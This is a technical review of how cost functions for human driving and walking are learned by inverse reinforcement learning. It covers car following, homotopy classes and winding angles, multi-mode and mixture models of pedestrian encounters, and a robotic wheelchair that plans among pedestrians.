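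Yang and colleagues then learned one set of weights from 30 cars that passed and another from 30 that stopped. Both sets cover acceleration, the gap to the car ahead, the car's heading and its sideways acceleration. The passing set adds the difference from the speed limit, and the stopping set adds the distance to the end of the queue. For stopping cars, Yang and colleagues assume that the end of the queue and the moment it starts moving can be predicted accurately.

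Two changes to the learning loop address problems in the original. The first rescales the features to the same magnitude before learning, so that none of them dominates the update merely because of its units. The second writes each weight as θ = exp(η) and updates η, which keeps every weight positive, so the loop can never reward violent driving. Each step in η is proportional to θ, so a shrinking weight shrinks more and more slowly and, with small steps, never quite reaches zero. This slows the collapse described earlier, but the objective still favours small weights.

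The weights describe an average driver. To personalise them, Yang and colleagues multiply the weights for speed and stopping position by a number λ and the weight for acceleration by 1 − λ. While a car approaches, they try several values of λ and keep the one whose trajectory best matches what the driver has done so far. This requires only a few seconds of observation, compared with the minutes of recordings in the highway study, but it reduces a driving style to one number. (No value of λ restores the average driver. At λ = 0.5, the weights for speed and acceleration are both halved, while the weight for the gap to the car ahead stays the same.)

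On 60 other cars from the same recordings of Lankershim Boulevard, the predicted positions over the next three seconds were off by 0.85 metres on average. Assuming constant speed and heading gave an error of 1.75 metres. The improvement is substantial, but constant speed is a weak baseline at a yellow light, where drivers brake or accelerate. The 0.85-metre error also depends on the rest of the system, including the continual adjustment of λ. Running the same system with equal weights would show how much the learned weights contribute.

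### Following another car

Car following is a simpler test because the car only moves along its lane. In *Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control and Impacts on Mixed Traffic*, Ozkan and Ma (2021) used the approximation to learn two drivers' styles from field recordings. For each driver, they cut three training trajectories and one test trajectory into three-second segments. The features were squared acceleration and the squared differences from a desired speed, the speed of the car ahead and a desired gap. On the test trajectories, the speed errors were 0.716 m/s for one driver and 0.447 m/s for the other.

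The learned weights, in the order just given, were 0.989, 0.064, 0.962 and 0.112 for the first driver and 0.970, 0.055, 0.867 and 0.132 for the second. Ozkan and Ma take these differences as evidence that the drivers have different preferences. Relative to acceleration, the second driver's weight on the gap is 20 per cent higher and the other two weights are around 10 per cent lower. Differences of this size could easily be chance, since there were only three training trajectories per driver and no estimate of how much the weights would vary between recordings. Applying each driver's weights to the other's test trajectory would have been a simple check, but they report errors only for each driver's own weights.

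The scale of the learned weights also comes largely from their starting point and the step sizes. All four weights started at 1, and each update had a fixed length, 0.2 at first and halved after every five rounds. These steps can never add up to more than 2, and after 30 rounds only about 0.03 of that distance remains, so the weights have to settle by then whether or not the features match. The distance from the starting point to zero is also exactly 2, so the schedule prevents the weights from collapsing to zero unless every step points straight at it. Two of the four weights ended close to their starting value.

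As in the highway study, one of the targets, the desired speed, comes from the recording. It is the driver's maximum speed within the segment. Computing it the same way for a test trajectory would require knowing some of the speeds that the model is supposed to predict.

Ozkan and Ma consider small errors acceptable because they replaced the expected features with those of the most likely trajectory. That explanation is plausible but untested. Testing it would have taken little computation because, with the first car's movement given, all four features are quadratic in the three free numbers that describe a segment. The model is therefore Gaussian, and a formula gives the expected features exactly.

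A single set of weights also fails to capture how much one driver's behaviour varies. Ozkan, Rocque and Ma (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning*, had one person drive nine car-following scenarios 30 times each in a simulator. They learned separate weights for each three-second segment, still using a single optimised trajectory each time, and fitted a probability distribution to the weights. To generate driving, they drew weights from this distribution and optimised a trajectory for each draw. This produces varied behaviour even though each trajectory is optimal for its weights.

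On 45 test trajectories, the new model's average speed error was 1.43 m/s, compared with 1.88 m/s for an earlier model with a single cost function. The error in acceleration fell from 0.77 to 0.56 m/s². Some of the gain may come from the way the new model also sorts driving into free motion, steady following and unsteady following, with different features for each. Because every segment gets its own weights, momentary clumsiness with the pedal appears as a temporary change in preferences. This is harmless for simulating realistic traffic, but misleading for someone who wants to know what the driver prefers.

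Ozkan and colleagues give two reasons for the remaining errors. The demonstrations may not be optimal for any weighted sum of the features, as Kuderer pointed out, and the method uses the most likely trajectory in place of the expectation.

### Newer systems and passengers

*Accelerating the Evolution of Personalized Automated Lane Change through Lesson Learning* (2024) makes the same substitution, using the features of the one planned trajectory as the "feature expectation". The method compares these with the features of an expert trajectory to correct the reward. It has a separate weight for each feature at each time step, so five features over 50 steps would need 250 weights. This allows a close fit to one lane change, but many of the 250 weights could change without affecting the fit.

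*An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) instead gave ten drivers in a simulator the same path to follow and estimated each driver's weights for deviations from it. The researchers therefore did not have to guess the target from where the driver ended up. But the weights describe how people steer along a prescribed path, which is only a small part of a driving style.

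Other recent work learns driving styles from passengers' preferences rather than by fitting a model to human driving. Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, learn a planner's cost function by repeatedly asking which driving style a passenger prefers. They use recordings of human driving only to guide which styles to try. In simulation, this found a good style faster and produced fewer unsuitable ones. Flaws in the recordings also matter less, because the passenger's later answers can correct a poor starting point. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) likewise tunes the cost weights of an optimising planner, again for a simulated passenger.

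In *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the weights on three of the planner's costs depend on the passenger, while the weight on collision risk stays fixed. But in the highway study, the weight for keeping clear of other vehicles was learned along with the rest, so a car that learned from a driver who habitually leaves small gaps would do the same.

*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) studied a driving function with a test group, but that function learns from people's implicit feedback. Driver satisfaction in that study would therefore not show whether weights fitted to recorded manoeuvres give a comfortable ride. Testing this would require people to ride with their own learned weights, someone else's and a sensible default, without knowing which was which.

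## What are homotopy classes, and how is one trajectory found in each?

Kuderer's highway planner has a target lane, but two people meeting in a corridor can pass on either side, so a model of their behaviour has to consider both. A gradient-based optimiser usually stays on the side where it starts, so we can run it once from each side to get a good trajectory for each. With several obstacles and several people, we need a precise definition of "side" and a way to generate the starting trajectories.

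### Homotopy

Think of a walker's path as a rubber band lying on the floor, pinned at the start and the goal, with the obstacles as posts. Two paths are homotopic if we can slide the band from one to the other without lifting it over a post. More formally, let p₁(t) and p₂(t) be paths that run from s to e as t goes from 0 to 1. They are homotopic if there is a continuous function H(t, γ) that never touches an obstacle and satisfies

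H(t, 0) = p₁(t), H(t, 1) = p₂(t), H(0, γ) = s, H(1, γ) = e.

As γ goes from 0 to 1, H turns p₁ into p₂ while the endpoints stay fixed. A homotopy class contains all the paths we can turn into one another this way.

With several people, Kuderer applies the same idea to composite trajectories. Two composite trajectories are homotopic if we can gradually change one into the other without anyone touching an obstacle or another person. In his example with two people and one obstacle, the class changes if one person goes round the other side of the obstacle, or if the two people pass each other on the other side.

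Timing now matters as well as position. Suppose Anna walks east from (−5, 0) to (5, 0) while Ben walks north from (0, −5) to (0, 5). Either can pass through (0, 0) first. Their paths are the same either way, but the two composite trajectories are in different classes because any gradual change from one to the other includes a collision.

### Winding angles

To see why, start with a simpler case: one walker, going from (−5, 0) to (5, 0), and an obstacle at the origin. The line from the obstacle to the walker points left at the start and right at the end. If the walker goes above the obstacle, the line turns clockwise through half a circle, which is an angle of −π. If the walker goes below, it turns anticlockwise and the angle is +π. This total signed angle is the winding angle. (Kuderer divides it by 2π and calls the result the winding number, so his values would be −½ and +½.)

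Wobbles in the path don't change the winding angle, because any extra turn they give the line is undone before the end. The start and the goal determine the line's first and last directions, so the possible winding angles are 2π apart. Here they are …, −3π, −π, π, 3π, …, where ±3π are the angles for walkers who circle the obstacle one extra time. If the goal were at (5, 5), the two direct ways round would have angles of −3π/4 and 5π/4.

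If we deform a path gradually, its winding angle also changes gradually, so it can't jump by 2π unless the path runs into the obstacle, where the line has no direction. All paths in one class therefore have the same winding angle. With a single obstacle, paths with the same winding angle are also in the same class. We can deform one into the other by describing each path by its distance from the obstacle and the angle turned so far, then blending these two quantities. The blended paths never touch the obstacle.

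For two moving people, we measure the angle through which the line from one to the other turns. If Anna crosses first, the line from her to Ben turns by −π, and if Ben crosses first, it turns by +π. When two people swap ends of a corridor, the angle is +π if both keep right and −π if both keep left. The angle is the same whichever person the line starts from.

Kretzschmar and colleagues list the winding angle of each person around each obstacle and of each pair of people, and call this list a fingerprint. For n people and o obstacles, it has n·o + n(n − 1)/2 different entries, or 15 for three people and four obstacles.

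To compute an entry, the program picks any point inside the obstacle, moves along the trajectory in small steps and adds up the changes in the line's direction. Subtracting the initial direction from the final one wouldn't be enough, because both are the same whichever way the trajectory goes round the obstacle. The line must turn by less than half a circle in each step, or the direction of the turn is ambiguous. To save time, the program takes longer steps where the line's direction hardly changes and shorter ones where it changes quickly.

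### Same angles, different classes

Kretzschmar and colleagues treat the fingerprint as unique to a homotopy class. Kuderer's dissertation is more careful and calls two paths homologous if they have the same winding angles round every obstacle. Homotopic paths are always homologous, but homologous paths need not be homotopic when there are two or more obstacles, because the angles don't record the order in which a path winds round the obstacles.

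In his example, two paths both have winding numbers of ½ around one obstacle and −½ around another, but we cannot deform one into the other without crossing an obstacle. An easier example to check is a walker who, on the way to the goal, circles obstacle A anticlockwise, then B anticlockwise, then A clockwise, then B clockwise. The extra turns cancel, so the winding angles are the same as if the walker had gone straight to the goal. But a rubber band laid along this path would stay caught on the two obstacles unless we removed one of them.

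Three people can produce the same effect without any obstacles if they walk side by side and weave through each other like the strands of a braid. After six crossings, they are back in their original order and the winding angle of every pair has returned to zero, but their paths are still braided.

People rarely walk like this. When they do, a program that relies on winding angles may treat two classes as one and discard a trajectory it should have kept, but it will never split a single class as long as it computes the angles correctly.

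Graph search can use much the same information while it builds a path. In *Topological Constraints in Search-based Robot Path Planning* (2012), Bhattacharya, Likhachev and Kumar label each path with an H-signature. In two dimensions, they treat positions as complex numbers and choose a point ζ inside each obstacle. The simplest version of the signature is the integral of dz/(z − ζ) along the path, which equals

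log(final distance from ζ / initial distance from ζ) + i × (winding angle).

The real part of the signature depends only on the end points, so two paths with the same ends have the same signature exactly when they have the same winding angle. In the example above, both ends are 5 metres from the obstacle, so the real part is zero and the signatures are −iπ and +iπ. A path's signature, like its length, is the sum of the values for its parts, so a search algorithm can update both whenever it extends a path. The idea also works in three or more dimensions.

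Bhattacharya and colleagues note that their method would find only one trajectory for two homotopy classes with the same signature. They consider homology a fair substitute for homotopy in most robotics problems, especially for finding the optimal path. It works less well when a robot drags a cable, because the cable stays where the robot has wound it. *Path Homotopy Invariants and their Application to Optimal Trajectory Planning* uses the homotopy class itself as the constraint, and the applications it mentions include tethered robots and teams that move objects with a flexible cable.

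### From a map to a list of routes

Winding angles can tell us whether two trajectories are in the same class, but they don't supply a trajectory. For that, Kuderer uses a Voronoi diagram, the set of points whose two nearest obstacles are equally far away. Its lines run down the middle of every gap, rather like the centre lines of streets. Every path through the free space has a counterpart on the diagram in the same homotopy class. The construction has five steps:

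1. Compute the diagram on a grid map. Waves spread out from all the obstacles at once, and the diagram consists of the cells where waves from different obstacles meet. Lines that lead into a corner and stop there are removed.
2. Place a dummy obstacle at the start and another at the goal. The diagram then forms a ring round each of them.
3. Turn the diagram into a graph. Junctions of three or more lines become vertices, and the lines between them become edges weighted by their length. Connect the start and the goal to the junctions on their rings, then delete the rings.
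4. Find the k shortest simple paths from start to goal, meaning paths that visit no vertex twice.
5. Fit a spline to each path by least squares, which has a closed-form solution.

If the rings stayed in the graph, a path could go either way around the dummy obstacle at its starting point, and the same class would appear more than once.

The graph is far smaller than the grid. Its V vertices and E edges divide the map into o regions, one for each obstacle. Every vertex has at least three edges and every edge has two ends, so 2E ≥ 3V. Combining this with Euler's formula for graphs drawn in the plane, V − E + o = 2, gives E ≤ 3o and V ≤ 2o. A map with a million cells and 20 obstacles would need at most 60 edges and 40 vertices. The best algorithm that Kuderer cites for finding k simple paths takes time proportional to k(E + V log V), so the search takes O(k · o log o).

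His own algorithm is a simpler variant of Dijkstra's shortest-path search. It continues until it has reached the goal k times, extends at most k paths from each vertex, and discards paths that contain loops. The limit of k per vertex can make it miss simple paths. If the k shortest routes to a junction have all used up another junction that they need later, none of them can continue, and the algorithm never tries a longer route that could. An algorithm designed for simple paths avoids the problem. (The printed pseudocode also stops extending paths one visit too early. With k = 1, it never leaves the start.)

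For one walker among static obstacles, using only simple paths also removes the ambiguity about winding angles, because no two different simple paths in the graph have the same angles. If two simple paths have the same angles, following one to the goal and the other back to the start gives a closed curve that winds zero times around every obstacle, and therefore zero times around every region of the graph. The number of windings changes across any edge that the curve uses more often in one direction than in the other, so the curve must use every edge equally often in both directions. For two simple paths, this means that they are the same path.

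### Adding other people

Kretzschmar and colleagues run this search for each person and combine the results. If each of two people has three routes, there are nine composite trajectories. These cover the ways around the obstacles, but in each one the people either pass each other in only one way or collide.

The program therefore looks for moments when two people come close. For each one, it adds a composite trajectory in which they pass each other on the other side, which changes their winding angle by 2π. The new trajectory can lead to further encounters, so the program repeats the check until no collisions remain. Kuderer also limits the number of classes and handles the earliest collisions first, so that a robot at least evaluates its options for the next few seconds.

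If two people's unoptimised routes never come close to each other, the method keeps only one way for them to pass. This avoids a lot of unnecessary work, but it can miss pairs who come close only after optimisation, when their routes cut corners instead of following the middle of the gaps.

The last stage optimises each composite trajectory separately with RPROP, a gradient method that uses only the sign of each partial derivative. Every control-point coordinate has its own step size, which grows while the sign stays the same and shrinks when it changes. The cost becomes infinite at a collision, but a large enough step can still move the trajectory to the other side of an obstacle. Kuderer therefore recomputes the winding angles after each step, and if any of them has changed, he rejects the step and continues with a smaller one.

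Each optimisation finds one trajectory with locally minimal cost in its class. That cost also helps determine how probable the class is. The optimisations are independent, so they can run in parallel.

### Speed and coverage

Kuderer tested the search and the optimisation for a single robot among static obstacles. His first experiment used a 1,000 by 1,000 cell map on which Bhattacharya and colleagues had run their search. Their method took 15.5 seconds to find the 10 best paths in different classes, while his took 0.7 seconds to process the map and find all 249 simple paths. The computers were only roughly comparable, but that can hardly explain the difference. A more likely reason is that a grid contains a huge number of paths within each class, while his graph contains one simple path for each.

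The two methods rank paths differently, though. The grid search looks for the lowest-cost path in each class, which can run close to the obstacles, whereas Kuderer measures length along the middle of the gaps. The 20 best paths from each method had 17 classes in common, so if a program keeps only the first 20, three of its classes depend on which method it uses.

In the second experiment, which had two obstacles and four classes, Kuderer compared his optimiser with a method by Kim and colleagues that solves a mixed-integer quadratic program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Kim and colleagues' method took 23.1, 12.5, 187.1 and 3.3 seconds to find the four trajectories, and Kuderer's took 0.33, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.69. He describes his method as orders of magnitude faster, which is true for three of the classes, but it was only about five times as fast for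 the fourth. The trajectories look similar. Their costs can't be compared directly, because Kim and colleagues use constraints to forbid collisions and minimise acceleration alone, while Kuderer adds a small penalty for being close to an obstacle. He also found the trajectories reasonable when he stopped his optimiser after 0.2 seconds, as a robot that replans five times a second would have to.

The third experiment matters most for the choice of k. Kuderer generated 100 random tasks on a 4 by 4 metre map with 20 obstacles. The cost combined travel time, acceleration and closeness to obstacles. For each task, he optimised a trajectory in every class without loops and took the one with the lowest cost as the global optimum. Then he checked where its class ranked in the list of shortest Voronoi paths. In the worst case it ranked 14th, so keeping only the ten shortest paths would have missed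 the best class in at least one task.

He compared this with rapidly exploring random trees, which grow branching paths towards randomly chosen points until one reaches the goal. In three of the 100 tasks, none of 100 such paths was in the best class. The comparison somewhat favours the Voronoi method, because that method also determined which class counted as best, so the experiment would not have shown whether it had overlooked one. Still, random sampling wastes effort on paths that the optimiser will turn into the same trajectory.

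None of these experiments tests the step that adds other ways for people to pass each other.

### Growth in the number of classes

Even one obstacle allows infinitely many classes, because a walker can circle it any number of times. Without such loops the number is finite, but it grows exponentially. Four people who all meet each other form six pairs, and each pair can pass on either side, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possibilities. If each person also has three routes round the obstacles, the total is 3⁴ × 64 = 5,184 classes. Optimising one trajectory per class, at 0.2 seconds each, would take about 17 minutes on one processor for one encounter and one setting of the weights.

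So any practical method has to leave out most classes. Kretzschmar and colleagues argue that in most situations a few classes have most of the probability, since long detours are unlikely. This is plausible when two people meet in a corridor, but in a crowd many classes can have similar costs, and the shortest routes may not include the most probable ones.

A robot can reduce the number of classes by predicting how pedestrians will move and planning only its own trajectory. *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach. It treats time as a third dimension, so each pedestrian's predicted motion becomes a slanted tube that the robot's trajectory must go around. With M pedestrians there can still be 2ᴹ classes without loops, or 4,096 for twelve pedestrians. The planner connects randomly sampled points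 into a graph, picks up to four promising trajectories in different classes and optimises them in parallel.

In 200 simulated runs along a corridor with twelve pedestrians, the robot took 13.6 seconds on average and avoided collisions in 93 per cent of runs when its planner also ran an ordinary optimiser without a prescribed class. With the ordinary optimiser alone, it took 14.0 seconds and avoided collisions in 90 per cent of runs. This average benefit is small, but it was larger in a crowd of 50, where the average cost of the executed trajectories fell from 2.25 to 1.05. De Groot and colleagues assume that pedestrians keep walking at the same velocity, so the planner doesn't account for people making room for the robot. A model of composite trajectories does account for this, but it has many more classes.

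De Groot and colleagues also compared winding angles with the H-signature. Both led to almost the same travel times and collision rates, but comparing classes took 0.3 milliseconds with winding angles and 2.1 with the H-signature. Winding angles had a drawback in this planner because its trajectories can end at different points, so the possible angles are no longer exactly 2π apart. The program needs a threshold for when the robot has passed someone, and they set it at half a radian, or about 29 degrees.

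### Several minima in one class, or none

Finding one trajectory per class would be enough if each class had exactly one local minimum. Kuderer can't guarantee this, but in his random maps, different starting trajectories in the same class always led to the same result. This is encouraging for one robot among static obstacles, but it is weaker evidence for several people, who can also adjust to each other.

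Consider two people who approach a narrow doorway from opposite sides, and suppose both keep right. Either one can go through first while the other waits. The winding angles are the same in both cases, because the people pass on the same side of each other and take the same route between the doorposts. The two cases are even homotopic in this model, which treats people as points. We can gradually move the place where they meet from one side of the door to the other, with both of them squeezing through together at the halfway stage. But squeezing through is expensive, so waiting on either side can be a local minimum. An optimiser that runs once per class would then find only one of them. (When Anna and Ben crossed in the open, the order did change the class. In the doorway it doesn't.)

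De Groot and colleagues account for this problem in their guarantee. Under certain conditions, the cost of their planner's trajectory is no higher than that of the worst local minimum in any class. One condition is that the planner finds every class that contains a trajectory the robot can physically follow, which they admit is hard to ensure in a crowd.

A class can also have no local minimum. In an example from de Groot and colleagues, an obstacle stands beside the path the robot should follow, and two optimisers start on different sides of it. They return different trajectories if the cost of leaving the path is low, but the same one if it is high, because the end of the trajectory is free to move to the other side of the obstacle. De Groot and colleagues conclude that an optimiser can leave the class it starts in, so they add a constraint at each time step that keeps the trajectory on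 its side of every obstacle. Kuderer's pedestrian model prevents this by fixing the end points, and his check after every optimisation step rules out other jumps between classes.

### When the scene changes

A homotopy class splits into two when a robot detects a new obstacle, and two classes merge when an obstacle disappears. Kretzschmar and colleagues keep the optimised trajectories from one planning cycle to the next, since an optimiser converges faster when it starts near the optimum. They recompute the winding angles whenever the scene changes, add trajectories for new classes and discard duplicates.

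They tested this on a robotic wheelchair. When it encountered an obstacle missing from its map, it planned a trajectory on each side and chose the more likely one. In another run, it predicted that an approaching pedestrian would take one side of the obstacle, but the pedestrian kept to the other. The wheelchair updated its prediction and changed sides.

De Groot and colleagues found that a robot that always took the lowest-cost trajectory switched between classes too readily, and its optimisers more often failed to find a feasible solution. Their planner therefore multiplies the cost of the previously chosen class by 0.75, so the robot switches only when another class is clearly better.

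The winding angle and cost of each class also change as people move. In the example with one obstacle, suppose the walker has reached (0, 1), directly above the obstacle. Continuing to the goal now has a winding angle of −π/2, while turning back and going most of the way round has an angle of 3π/2. Both classes still exist, but only the first is a sensible choice. The same happens when someone cuts a recording into demonstrations. If a demonstration begins just before two people pass each other, they have already chosen a side, and the other class has a much higher cost than when they chose.

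## How are the best trajectories of several classes combined into one model?

Optimising once per homotopy class gives a robot a short list of trajectories and their costs. Kuderer and colleagues kept the best trajectory of every class rather than only the cheapest overall. Kretzschmar and colleagues describe this method as approximating the feature expectation with Dirac distributions at the modes, so a single point represents each class.

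### Weighting the modes

Let x\*ₖ be the mode of class k and cₖ = θᵀf(x\*ₖ) its cost. In the maximum entropy model a trajectory's probability density is proportional to exp(−cost), so the natural weight for each mode is

wₖ = exp(−cₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−cⱼ),

and the multi-mode approximation is

E[f] ≈ Σₖ wₖ f(x\*ₖ).

Two modes with costs of 10 and 11 get weights of 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73 and 0.27. Costs of 110 and 111 would give the same weights, since the weights depend only on the difference in cost. The formula uses only the costs of the modes and ignores class width, meaning how much trajectory space around each mode has nearly as low a cost.

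A made-up example shows what the extra modes contribute. Suppose that only acceleration and closeness to the other person matter, and that both weights are 1. The best pass on the left has an acceleration feature of 6 and a closeness feature of 4, so it costs 10. The best pass on the right has features of 8 and 3, so it costs 11. These costs give the two passes probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27, so the approximate expectation is 0.73 × 6 + 0.27 × 8 = 6.54 for acceleration and 3.73 for closeness. If 73 of 100 pairs of walkers pass on the left and the rest on the right, all along the best trajectory for their side, their average features match these expectations and learning stops.

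The single-mode loop would learn the wrong weights from these data. It compares the walkers' average features, 6.54 for acceleration and 3.73 for closeness, with those of the left pass alone, 6 and 4, so it lowers the weight on acceleration and raises the weight on closeness. Once the right pass costs less than the left, the updates reverse. The weights therefore hover around values that give both sides equal cost, as if the walkers had no preference, although nearly three quarters of them went left.

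### What the multi-mode loop minimises

As with the single-mode loop, we can work out which function the updates reduce. For a demonstration x̃ in class k, it is

M(θ) = [θᵀf(x̃) − cₖ] − log wₖ.

The bracketed term is how much more the demonstration costs than the best trajectory in its class. The last term measures how improbable that class, k, is under the model. It is zero if the model assigns class k a probability of one, and large if the probability is low. Neither term can be negative.

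Writing out log wₖ makes cₖ cancel, which leaves

M(θ) = θᵀf(x̃) + log Σⱼ exp(−cⱼ).

When the mode is unique, the gradient of cⱼ with respect to θ is f(x\*ⱼ). The gradient of M, averaged over the demonstrations, is therefore f̃ − Σₖ wₖ f(x\*ₖ), and the multi-mode update steps in the opposite direction. M is also convex, because each −cⱼ is a maximum of linear functions of θ and the logarithm of a sum of exponentials preserves convexity. So the search can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global, as long as the optimiser finds the lowest-cost trajectory in each class.

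The surprise term restores some of the scale that the single-mode approximation loses, because the size of θ then reflects how reliably people choose the lower-cost class. In the example, doubling both weights gives costs of 20 and 22, which raises the probability of a left pass from 73 to 88 per cent. If 88 of 100 pairs had passed on the left, larger weights would have fitted better.

But the excess cost within each class still pulls the weights towards zero. Suppose the demonstrations cost 0.1 more on average than the best trajectory on their own side, measured with both weights at 1. If we keep the ratio of the weights fixed, M is lowest when both are about 0.53. If the average excess is 0.23 or more, M is lowest when both are zero. Small weights make all classes look about equally likely. This is consistent with Kretzschmar and colleagues' criticism that the 2012 method favours samples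 from highly unlikely homotopy classes when it learns from imperfect human demonstrations.

### The 2012 experiments

Kuderer and colleagues tested their predictions of pedestrian movement against the social forces model, which Helbing and Molnár proposed in 1995. That model treats a walker rather like a particle, moved by the sum of a force that pulls the walker towards the goal and others that push the walker away from obstacles and people. Kuderer and colleagues report that their method outperformed this model, and they also used their method to navigate a real robot. Gradient-based optimisation also appeared to find the most likely trajectory within each class, a result the group relied on later.

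Beating social forces is only indirect evidence for the weighted modes, because the two methods also differ in another way: the weighted-mode method models the whole encounter in advance, while social forces computes motion from moment to moment. Kretzschmar and colleagues later found that social forces seems to simulate crowds well but has shortcomings in predicting individuals, particularly when they evade each other, so it is a fairly weak baseline for two people meeting in a corridor.

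### Giving the classes their own weights

In an empty corridor that is the same on both sides, every pass on the left has a mirror image on the right with the same travel time, velocity, acceleration and clearance. The two modes therefore have equal costs for any θ, so the multi-mode approximation predicts a 50:50 split. Real pedestrians often prefer one side, and Kuderer notes that the preference differs between cultures.

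The mixture model, which Kretzschmar, Kuderer and Burgard presented in 2014 and which the 2016 article by Kretzschmar and colleagues develops further, describes an encounter in two stages. The people first settle on a homotopy class ψ, then on a trajectory x within it:

p(x) = P(ψ) · p(x | ψ).

Within a class, p(x | ψ) is the usual maximum entropy model, proportional to exp(−θᵀf(x)) but normalised over that class only. The choice of class has a maximum entropy model of its own,

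P(ψ) ∝ exp(−Θᵀg(ψ)),

where g(ψ) is a vector of class features and Θ contains their weights. Kretzschmar and colleagues propose three such features:

- **Passing side.** This adds up the winding angles between people, so it is positive for passing on the right and negative for passing on the left. In Kuderer's units, two people who swap places score +1 or −1, and a weight of Θ makes the odds of passing left e^(2Θ) to 1. A weight of about 0.5 gives the 73:27 split from before, even in a symmetric corridor.
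- **Walking through a group.** This counts how often someone passes two members of the same group on different sides. A positive weight keeps a robot from going between parents and their children, for instance, provided that it can recognise who belongs together.
- **The cost of the best trajectory in the class.** This is the cₖ of the multi-mode approximation, now with a weight λ of its own.

If the third feature is the only one and λ = 1, P(ψ) equals the multi-mode weight wₖ. The costs of 10 and 11 give a split of 88:12 with λ = 2 and 62:38 with λ = 0.5.

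Kuderer illustrates the effect of the weights with one walker and two obstacles separated by a narrow gap. With a low weight on closeness to obstacles, the most likely trajectories go straight through the gap. When he raises that weight from 1 to 10, going around the outside becomes more likely, even though the path is longer. Adding a weight on the passing side then shifts probability to the left.

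### What the separation gains and assumes

We could model a preference for one side without two stages by adding the winding angle to the trajectory features f. The angle is the same for all trajectories in a class, so it would change the weights wₖ without moving any mode.

In the original maximum entropy model, the probability of a class is its share of the partition function, so comparing classes requires integrating exp(−cost) over each one. A sampler that stays within one class can estimate the average features there, but its samples don't directly give the integral. The mixture model doesn't need this integral because P(ψ) depends only on the class features. The sampler can therefore start at the mode of each class without ever having to cross the improbable region between two classes.

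The mixture model also allows people to be consistent in choosing a class but erratic in following its best trajectory, or the reverse. In the original model, the size of θ controls both how widely walkers scatter around the best trajectory and how reliably they choose the lower-cost class. Suppose the θ that fits the scatter gives left a cost 1 lower than right, which predicts that 73 per cent of walkers go left, but 88 per cent do. The original model has to compromise between fitting the scatter and fitting this split, while the mixture model can fit both by keeping θ and setting λ = 2.

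This flexibility can lose information about θ. Kretzschmar and colleagues fit the class weights to match the observed class features, and separately fit θ to match the observed trajectory features, with expectations computed within a given class. If each demonstration is compared only with trajectories in its own class, the choice of class has no influence on θ. For example, walkers may take a long way round a kiosk to avoid squeezing between it and a wall. Their detour suggests that they value clearance, but θ reflects only how far they stay from the kiosk during the detour. The advantage is that a habit of keeping right can't distort θ.

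The model assumes that the cost weights θ are the same in every class. This assumption would fail if people with different weights chose different classes. For example, commuters in a hurry might take the narrow gap and accelerate hard, while people out for a stroll go around and walk smoothly. A single θ would then describe an average of the two groups, and the model would predict gentler acceleration in the gap than the commuters show.

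Both stages also assume that everyone in the encounter minimises a single shared cost, though that cost can give some people priority over others. In an example by Kuderer, raising the weight on one person's travel time from 1 to 10 makes the others clear the way, but only because the model assumes they all agree that this person comes first. Kretzschmar and colleagues consider cooperation a reasonable assumption in an office, but say that a model of an evacuation, where people put themselves first, would need ideas from game theory.

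### Using the model on a robot

A robot that first predicts how pedestrians will move and then plans around them has a circular problem, because the pedestrians will react to its plan. The composite trajectory avoids this by including the robot as one of the agents, so a single optimisation produces both the prediction for the pedestrians and the plan for the robot. The robot's travel time or clearance can have different weights, so it doesn't have to behave like a pedestrian.

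The robot chooses the class with the lowest Θᵀg(ψ) and follows the best trajectory in that class, which Kretzschmar and colleagues say worked best in their experiments. Drawing a class at random from P(ψ) and then a trajectory from p(x | ψ) would imitate people most faithfully, but sampling takes too long while the robot is moving. Kuderer adds that the robot would also need some way to stick to one plan.

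A robot behaves the same whether its chosen class has a probability of 51 or 99 per cent. If the only class feature is the cost of the best trajectory, the robot always follows the lowest-cost trajectory overall, for any positive λ. The overall scale of θ affects the robot's movements only when costs are weighed against the passing side or walking through a group. Successful driving is therefore weak evidence that the model predicts how often people pass on each side.

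The robot replans five times a second. It keeps moving during the 0.2 seconds the optimiser takes, so it starts each new plan from the position it expects to have reached by then. This avoids a jump between the old trajectory and the new one. The robot assumes that pedestrians move at constant velocity during this interval.

The joint model covers only the next ten seconds, because longer trajectories take longer to optimise and predictions of how people will cooperate become less certain further into the future. To plan beyond that, the robot finds a separate path for each agent with A\* and uses the point on that path ten seconds away as the agent's temporary goal.

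This requires knowing where the pedestrians are going. In the robot experiments, Kretzschmar and colleagues assumed known goals, but they also show how to infer them. For someone who has walked from A to B, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a goal C as proportional to

exp(−cost of the walk so far) · Z(B→C) / Z(A→C) · P(C),

where Z(B→C) is the partition function for all ways to continue from B to C, and P(C) is the probability of the goal before anyone has seen the walk. We can replace each partition function with exp(−cost of the best trajectory), in the spirit of the mode approximations. The exponent then becomes minus the detour: the cost so far, plus the lowest cost from B to C, minus the lowest cost from A to C.

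Suppose the walk so far has cost 4. For one door, the best continuation costs 6 and the best trajectory from the start costs 10, so there is no detour. For another door, these costs are 8 and 9.5, so the detour is 4 + 8 − 9.5 = 2.5. If both doors were equally likely beforehand, the first is now about 12 times as likely as the second. Doubling the weights would raise this ratio to about 150, so the scale of θ strongly affects the inferred goal probabilities.

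Several optimised trajectories are also useful when a person shares control with the planner. Kretzschmar and colleagues let a wheelchair user point a joystick in the preferred direction and added a cost equal to the squared angle between that direction and each trajectory's direction. They used this cost only to choose between trajectories that had already been optimised. In a corridor with two obstacles, the user pushed the joystick left in front of the second obstacle, and the wheelchair switched to the trajectory on the left. This could help people who can't control a wheelchair precisely, because they only have to indicate a side and the planner steers.

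### Wheelchair trials and the comparison with A\*

The robot was an electric wheelchair with two laser scanners at the front and a desktop computer on the back. It detected pedestrians in the laser data without external sensors. A separate safety system could slow it down whenever a collision was close, regardless of the planner's commands.

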